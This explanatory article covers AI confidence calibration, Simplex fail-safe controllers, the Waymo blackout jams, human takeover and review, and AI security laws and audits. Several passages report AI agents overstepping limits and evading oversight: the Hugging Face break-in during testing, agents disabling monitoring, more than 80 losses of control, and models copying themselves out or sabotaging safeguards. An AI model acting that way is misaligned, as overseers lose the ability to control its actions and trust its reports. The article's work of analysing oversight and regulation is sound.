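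When asked how sure it is, a language model often gives a percentage that is too high. Developers can instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that these are spread over many possible answers. "Paris" and "It is Paris" mean the same thing, yet each gets only part of the probability. The paper therefore has one model defend an answer step by step while another looks for weaknesses and accepts, challenges or rejects it.

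Confidence scores can still be useful. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on four-option multiple-choice questions. When the model had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right, and its calibrated confidence predicted which answers were wrong. In another 1,000 trials, it could decline to answer, and its confidence predicted when it would do so about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors the researchers compared. This is good evidence that the model's choice to decline follows a real internal signal. But the result may not carry over to long written answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

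### A simple controller behind a complex one

Selective prediction reduces the number of errors but can't rule out a disastrous one. For machines that move, engineers can sometimes do better with the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully check, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safety controller is ready to take over, and a decision module monitors the machine and chooses between them.

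*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two sets of states that the design depends on. A state includes values such as position and speed. Admissible states satisfy all the safety limits. Recoverable states are those from which the safety controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. A car heading at high speed toward a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

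1. Engineers define the admissible states.
2. They build the safety controller and work out which states are recoverable.
3. While the machine runs, the complex controller proposes an action.
4. The decision module checks whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after that action.
5. If so, the machine carries out the action. If not, the safety controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

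For example, a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the decision module checks the robot ten times a second, the robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to start braking once a wall is less than 2.2 metres away. If it checked only once a second, it would have to start braking at 4 metres. The robot stops in time whatever the complex controller proposes, even if it proposes driving straight at the wall.

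Aircraft already use this approach. Auto GCAS keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Cars are harder to protect because the obstacles also move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that repeatedly calculates everywhere the vehicle could soon be. It switches controllers if this area overlaps with an obstacle or with the area another vehicle could reach.

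Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, but they must prove that the safety controller keeps the machine within its limits from every recoverable state, and that the decision module always switches to it before the machine leaves those states. Both programs must also be free of coding errors, a condition that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) includes in its definition of the safety controller. The proofs rely on a mathematical description of the machine. If a wet floor increases the robot's stopping distance to 3 metres, the proof is still valid for that description but no longer applies to the robot.

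Engineers can allow for a wet floor by assuming weaker braking, but then the safety controller takes over more often and the robot gets less done. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes that quick checks, which look only one step ahead, can be overly cautious for this reason. Other designs do more of the safety proof while the machine runs. Some check a complete sequence of commands before carrying it out and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

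The Simplex design suits aircraft and robots because engineers can measure their states, predict how they move and agree that a crash is bad. None of these conditions holds for free text. No instrument measures how close a conversation is to causing harm, and the same sentence may help one reader and endanger another. There is also no agreed safe state for text, since even silence can harm a caller with chest pain.

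The idea works better for what an AI agent does than for what it writes. A program outside the model could let an agent delete a file only after confirming that a working backup exists, so that the operator can reverse the deletion. An email to a stranger can't be undone, so the agent would need approval to send one. This gives much weaker assurance than the proof for a robot, because someone has to decide whether each action is reversible.

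### When many cars stop at once

Choosing a safe state can be hard even for a machine such as a driverless car. Engineers call the car's safe state the minimal-risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a British standards definition, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull over to the hard shoulder and slow down gently. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged forward sensor may have to halt immediately.

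These definitions apply to one vehicle at a time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The outage also produced so many requests that the workers fell behind, and cars stood still waiting for answers.

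In a later filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when the number of requests rose sharply, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not continue without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. The count exaggerates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes cars in ordinary traffic jams.

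Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for its whole fleet at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, each worker would have had about 12 cars to handle, even without requests from other cities. CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, while Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests in its filing. Both may have contributed. The city also had trouble reaching Waymo and succeeded only after the mayor called personally.

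A car that stops and waits for confirmation is failing closed, which is sensible for a single car. It did harm here because one event triggered this response in hundreds of cars within the same few hours. Waymo acknowledged to the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

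Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond earlier. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there then make fewer requests because the blackout explains the dark lights. These changes address the cause of the December jam, but they remove some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the cars have to make more decisions correctly without help.

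A similar jam with a different cause occurred on 4 July 2026. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that one disabled Waymo car held up a line of other Waymo cars, which waited behind it instead of driving around. Human drivers slowly realized they had to pass the whole line. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The July jam supports his point that fixing the last problem isn't enough.

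Operators therefore need a plan for the whole fleet as well as for each car. They can limit how many cars wait on one street, send cars away from a troubled area early, and keep enough people available to move stuck cars. Sometimes the safest choice is not to operate in certain conditions. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Such an order is like selective prediction for a whole type of road, but it doesn't depend on the car detecting its own errors.

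### Handing over to a person

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. The driver may be reading or watching a film and first has to work out what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds in one collection of 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Many drivers need much longer than the average, so a warning based on the average comes too late for them.

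*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a driving-simulator experiment, had 30 people take over driving in 18 situations. The researchers varied how far the drivers could see, how closely the car followed the one ahead, and how that car changed its speed. Drivers reacted after 3.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.62 seconds), and none of the three factors significantly affected this time. The time they then took to control the situation depended on the distance to the car ahead and on its change of speed. In critical situations, most people braked. After several takeovers, the participants probably expected more requests, so drivers in everyday traffic may react more slowly. Liang and colleagues also found that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

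*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which people reacted fastest with a three-second warning to take over, but most safely with a seven-second warning. In another study, drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

The system also has to detect that it needs help. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong output, it may give no warning, and a warning it does give may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that exceeded their abilities. On average, one car issued its warning 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, about a fifth of the average time a driver needs. A driver who relied on the warning would have had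 almost no chance of preventing the departure.

People can't keep up the constant supervision that would solve this problem, because each uneventful hour gives them another reason to trust the system, and their attention drifts. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". Her whole job was to watch the road, so telling people to pay attention is not enough. Office reviewers face the same problem. If a model is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will look 99% accurate.

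Too much work can undermine review even when the reviewers are careful. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims an hour and its model passes 200 of them to staff, who can review 250. After a flood, many claims look unfamiliar and the model passes on 600 an hour. The backlog grows by 350 an hour, so after two hours a new claim waits almost three hours. The operator may be tempted to lower the threshold or rush the staff just when the model is least reliable. After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that robotaxi companies should have backup remote staff for such events.

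### When does human review help?

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling correct answers. In the original insurance example, the 2,000 claims passed on contain 500 wrong answers and 1,500 right ones. If reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when:

500 × *c* > 1,500 × *s*, or *c* > 3*s*

| What happens to the 2,000 claims | Errors among them | Errors in all 10,000 claims |
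| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answers stand | 500 | 800 (8%) |
| Reviewers correct 90% of the wrong answers and spoil 2% of the right ones | 80 | 380 (3.8%) |
| Reviewers correct 40% and spoil 20% | 600 | 900 (9%) |

In the last row, the insurer pays for 2,000 reviews and gets worse decisions than it would without them. If it sent all 10,000 claims to the reviewers, there would be 11.5 right answers for every wrong one, and *c* would have to be more than 11.5 times *s*. Review therefore works better when a good confidence score selects the cases.

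Human review works better when the decision can wait. A reviewer can spend ten minutes on an insurance claim, but a driver can't take that long to respond to a lane departure. The reviewer should have information the model didn't have, such as what the customer said in a phone call, because someone who sees only the form the model saw may make the same mistake. It can help if reviewers give their own answer before they see the model's, so that they can't simply agree with it.

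Operators also need to measure how well their reviewers do. They can measure *c* and *s* directly by mixing in cases with known answers, including some that the model got wrong. They should include a busy day, since reviewers who do well with 20 cases may do badly with 200. While a case waits for review, the system needs a default that does little harm. An insurer can pay for emergency accommodation and decide on the rest of the claim later, but a car that waits in an intersection obstructs traffic.

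## What do standards and laws require, and who checks?

Operators adopt most of the protections described so far voluntarily, and outsiders usually have to take their word that the protections work. Governments began to change this in 2025 and 2026. A binding law lets a regulator or court penalize a company that breaks it. A voluntary standard is a published list of measures that a company may follow, often because a customer insists on it. A company promise has no legal force of its own, although a misleading one can violate consumer-protection law.

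| Instrument | Force | What it requires | Whom it covers | From when | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Makers of high-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the maker, sometimes an outside testing body |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Adversarial testing, security, incident reports | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission |
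| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety plan, incident reports | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | A published safety plan, incident reports | Developers of the largest models | January 2027 | A state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's AI law | Law | Annual audits | Developers of the largest models | Audits from 2028 | Auditors |
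| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Detailed security measures, testing, incident deadlines | Companies that sign | July 2025 | European Commission |
| NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Security controls | Any organization | Still in development | The user |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Security controls, testing, monitoring | Makers and operators of AI systems | 2025 | The user, or a customer who insists |
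| White House accord | Promise | Internal controls, an outside auditor | Six companies | September 2026 | The auditor, without legal penalties |

### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Robustness includes coping with faults, and the article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do so. Cybersecurity includes, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. Of the laws in the table, this one comes closest to requiring fail-safe design.

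A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to define "appropriate". Most makers of systems for sensitive uses will assess their own compliance. Medical devices often already need approval from an outside testing body, which will then check the AI too.

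Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took almost four times that many. The developer must test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

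The article doesn't define adequate security. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. They keep a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypt the weights, limit access and have external reviewers check their security. The code also covers models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage their own safeguards. Developers have five days to make a first report of a serious security breach, including theft of the weights. They don't have to apply the security measures to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

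The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. But according to Mondaq, that figure refers to a separate set about copyright and training data, so far fewer companies may have been questioned about security. The Commission has not named the companies.

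A request for information is an early step. A company risks a fine if its reply is incorrect or misleading, and the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the reply is insufficient. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, and that in extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its recall. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel.

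In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarizes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by researchers such as Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The planned test environments could partly meet this demand. They would show how a model behaves but not whether a developer had left an old key valid, so checking security also requires access to the developer's own systems.

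### The United States

No federal law sets security requirements specifically for advanced AI models. The main federal guidance comes from NIST. Federal agencies already have to apply its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems, and NIST's planned overlays would adapt the catalogue to AI. For example, the catalogue requires least privilege, and an overlay for agents could specify that an agent's key must work for only one model.

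NIST published a concept paper for its AI overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one of them in January 2026. On 20 October 2026, it announced a new name for the project, previously called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", because a presidential order of 29 September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses, one of them for AI developers, but no final overlay, so fourteen months after the concept paper, companies still couldn't get exact settings from NIST.

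NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It applies the agency's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. A manager could use the profile to set priorities, while an engineer would need something like the overlays to know which settings to change.

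Three states have binding rules for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they keep unreleased weights from being stolen or altered. Developers choose the measures, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own framework. They also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. A theft that injures no one could therefore go unreported in California even if the EU code would require a signatory to report it within five days.

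New York's RAISE Act is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois will add annual audits from 2028. Some states are also setting requirements for the AI they buy. In September 2026, Oregon's governor ordered purchasing rules for AI that include independent safety reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

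The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. On 26 November it was still in a House committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover systems that took over $100 million of computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

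The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that case. It covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and the break-in began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The testing exclusion spares developers from reporting every success of a red team. But an exercise that damages someone else's systems is more than a test, so lawmakers could limit the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

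### The United Kingdom's code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the safe disposal of old data and models. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification a few months later and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's requirements include training staff, securing the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring the running system.

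The standard sets a baseline for ordinary AI systems and isn't designed to stop a spy agency. It could still prevent many break-ins, because it addresses basic failures like the exposed servers and missing logins that Intruder found on the open internet. No British law requires companies to follow the standard, but a hospital buying an AI system can make it a condition of the contract, which gives the hospital a legal claim if the supplier ignores it.

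### Voluntary promises and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. An auditor could still make a difference if it is free to choose what to test and to publish what it finds, but it would add little if it only reads documents that the company selects.

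Developers also set rules for themselves. OpenAI, for example, requires that the failure of one workload must not open a route to the internet. This rule is more specific than anything in Article 15 and came within months of the incidents that prompted it, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent American enforcement case so far relies on laws much older than the AI industry. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable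 Relief* cites the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because California courts can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and of misleading the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight. He notes in the complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. If he wins on the deception charge, other developers will have to treat their public statements about security as commitments a court can enforce.

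No court has yet ruled on these claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Without the total number of tests and a description of each case, nobody can tell how often this happens or how much harm it did. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other labs did have similar incidents, which supports setting rules for the whole industry but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

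The case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a state that can legally demand records has trouble getting them, a customer who sends a questionnaire is unlikely to learn much.

Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A company that publishes little gives prosecutors less evidence, so such suits may discourage openness. Mandatory incident reports reduce this problem because a company can't avoid them by staying silent.

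### Do rules improve security or only the paperwork?

Supporters of regulation argue that companies underinvest in security because other people bear much of the harm. A large enough fine can make the investment worthwhile. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion is considering a security team of 100 people, the size RAND recommends at SL4, at $300,000 each, or $30 million a year. The largest fine under Article 55 would be $600 million, so the team pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a fine by 5 percentage points. Under SB 53, the team would have to prevent 30 maximum-penalty violations a year to cover its cost. On these invented figures, only the European fine is a serious financial incentive, though a Californian penalty would also bring publicity.

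Rules also protect careful companies from careless competitors. A less scrupulous rival could have used OpenAI's two-week training pause in August to catch up. If every developer has to meet the same standard, a company that pauses loses less ground to its rivals.

Critics reply that checklists go out of date. In 2024, RAND recommended installing updates on production systems within 21 days. That was reasonable when skilled people needed some time to turn a published fix into an attack, but it may be far too slow now that a model can do much of the work. A law can avoid this problem by requiring only an "appropriate" level of security, but then neither the company nor the inspector knows exactly what to check. Leaving the details to a standard that experts update regularly is a sensible compromise, though such work can be slow, as NIST's overlays show.

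The other objection is that companies may put their effort into documents that satisfy an inspector. Two incidents from 2026 support this. LiteLLM's release system required two approvals and produced valid signatures, so on paper the malicious October release met both requirements. In February, Anthropic rated one of its bioweapon-related risks as very low without knowing that its filters were off for contractors. An auditor who only read the filter's test results would probably have agreed with that rating, but trying the filter on the contractors' platform would have revealed the gap in minutes.

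These cases support better audits, because an auditor can test whether a control works instead of asking whether it exists. Testing requires access to live systems and staff with the skills of a good red team, and such people are scarce. Auditors also find it harder to stay independent when the developer chooses and pays them.

There is little direct evidence yet on whether mandatory audits of AI developers improve security, since Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. The EU's only public enforcement so far has been to ask questions, and California's case has barely started. Congress may intervene before the first Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have the federal government license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, it would also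 bar states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stricter rules, but a week later she had not published the revised text.
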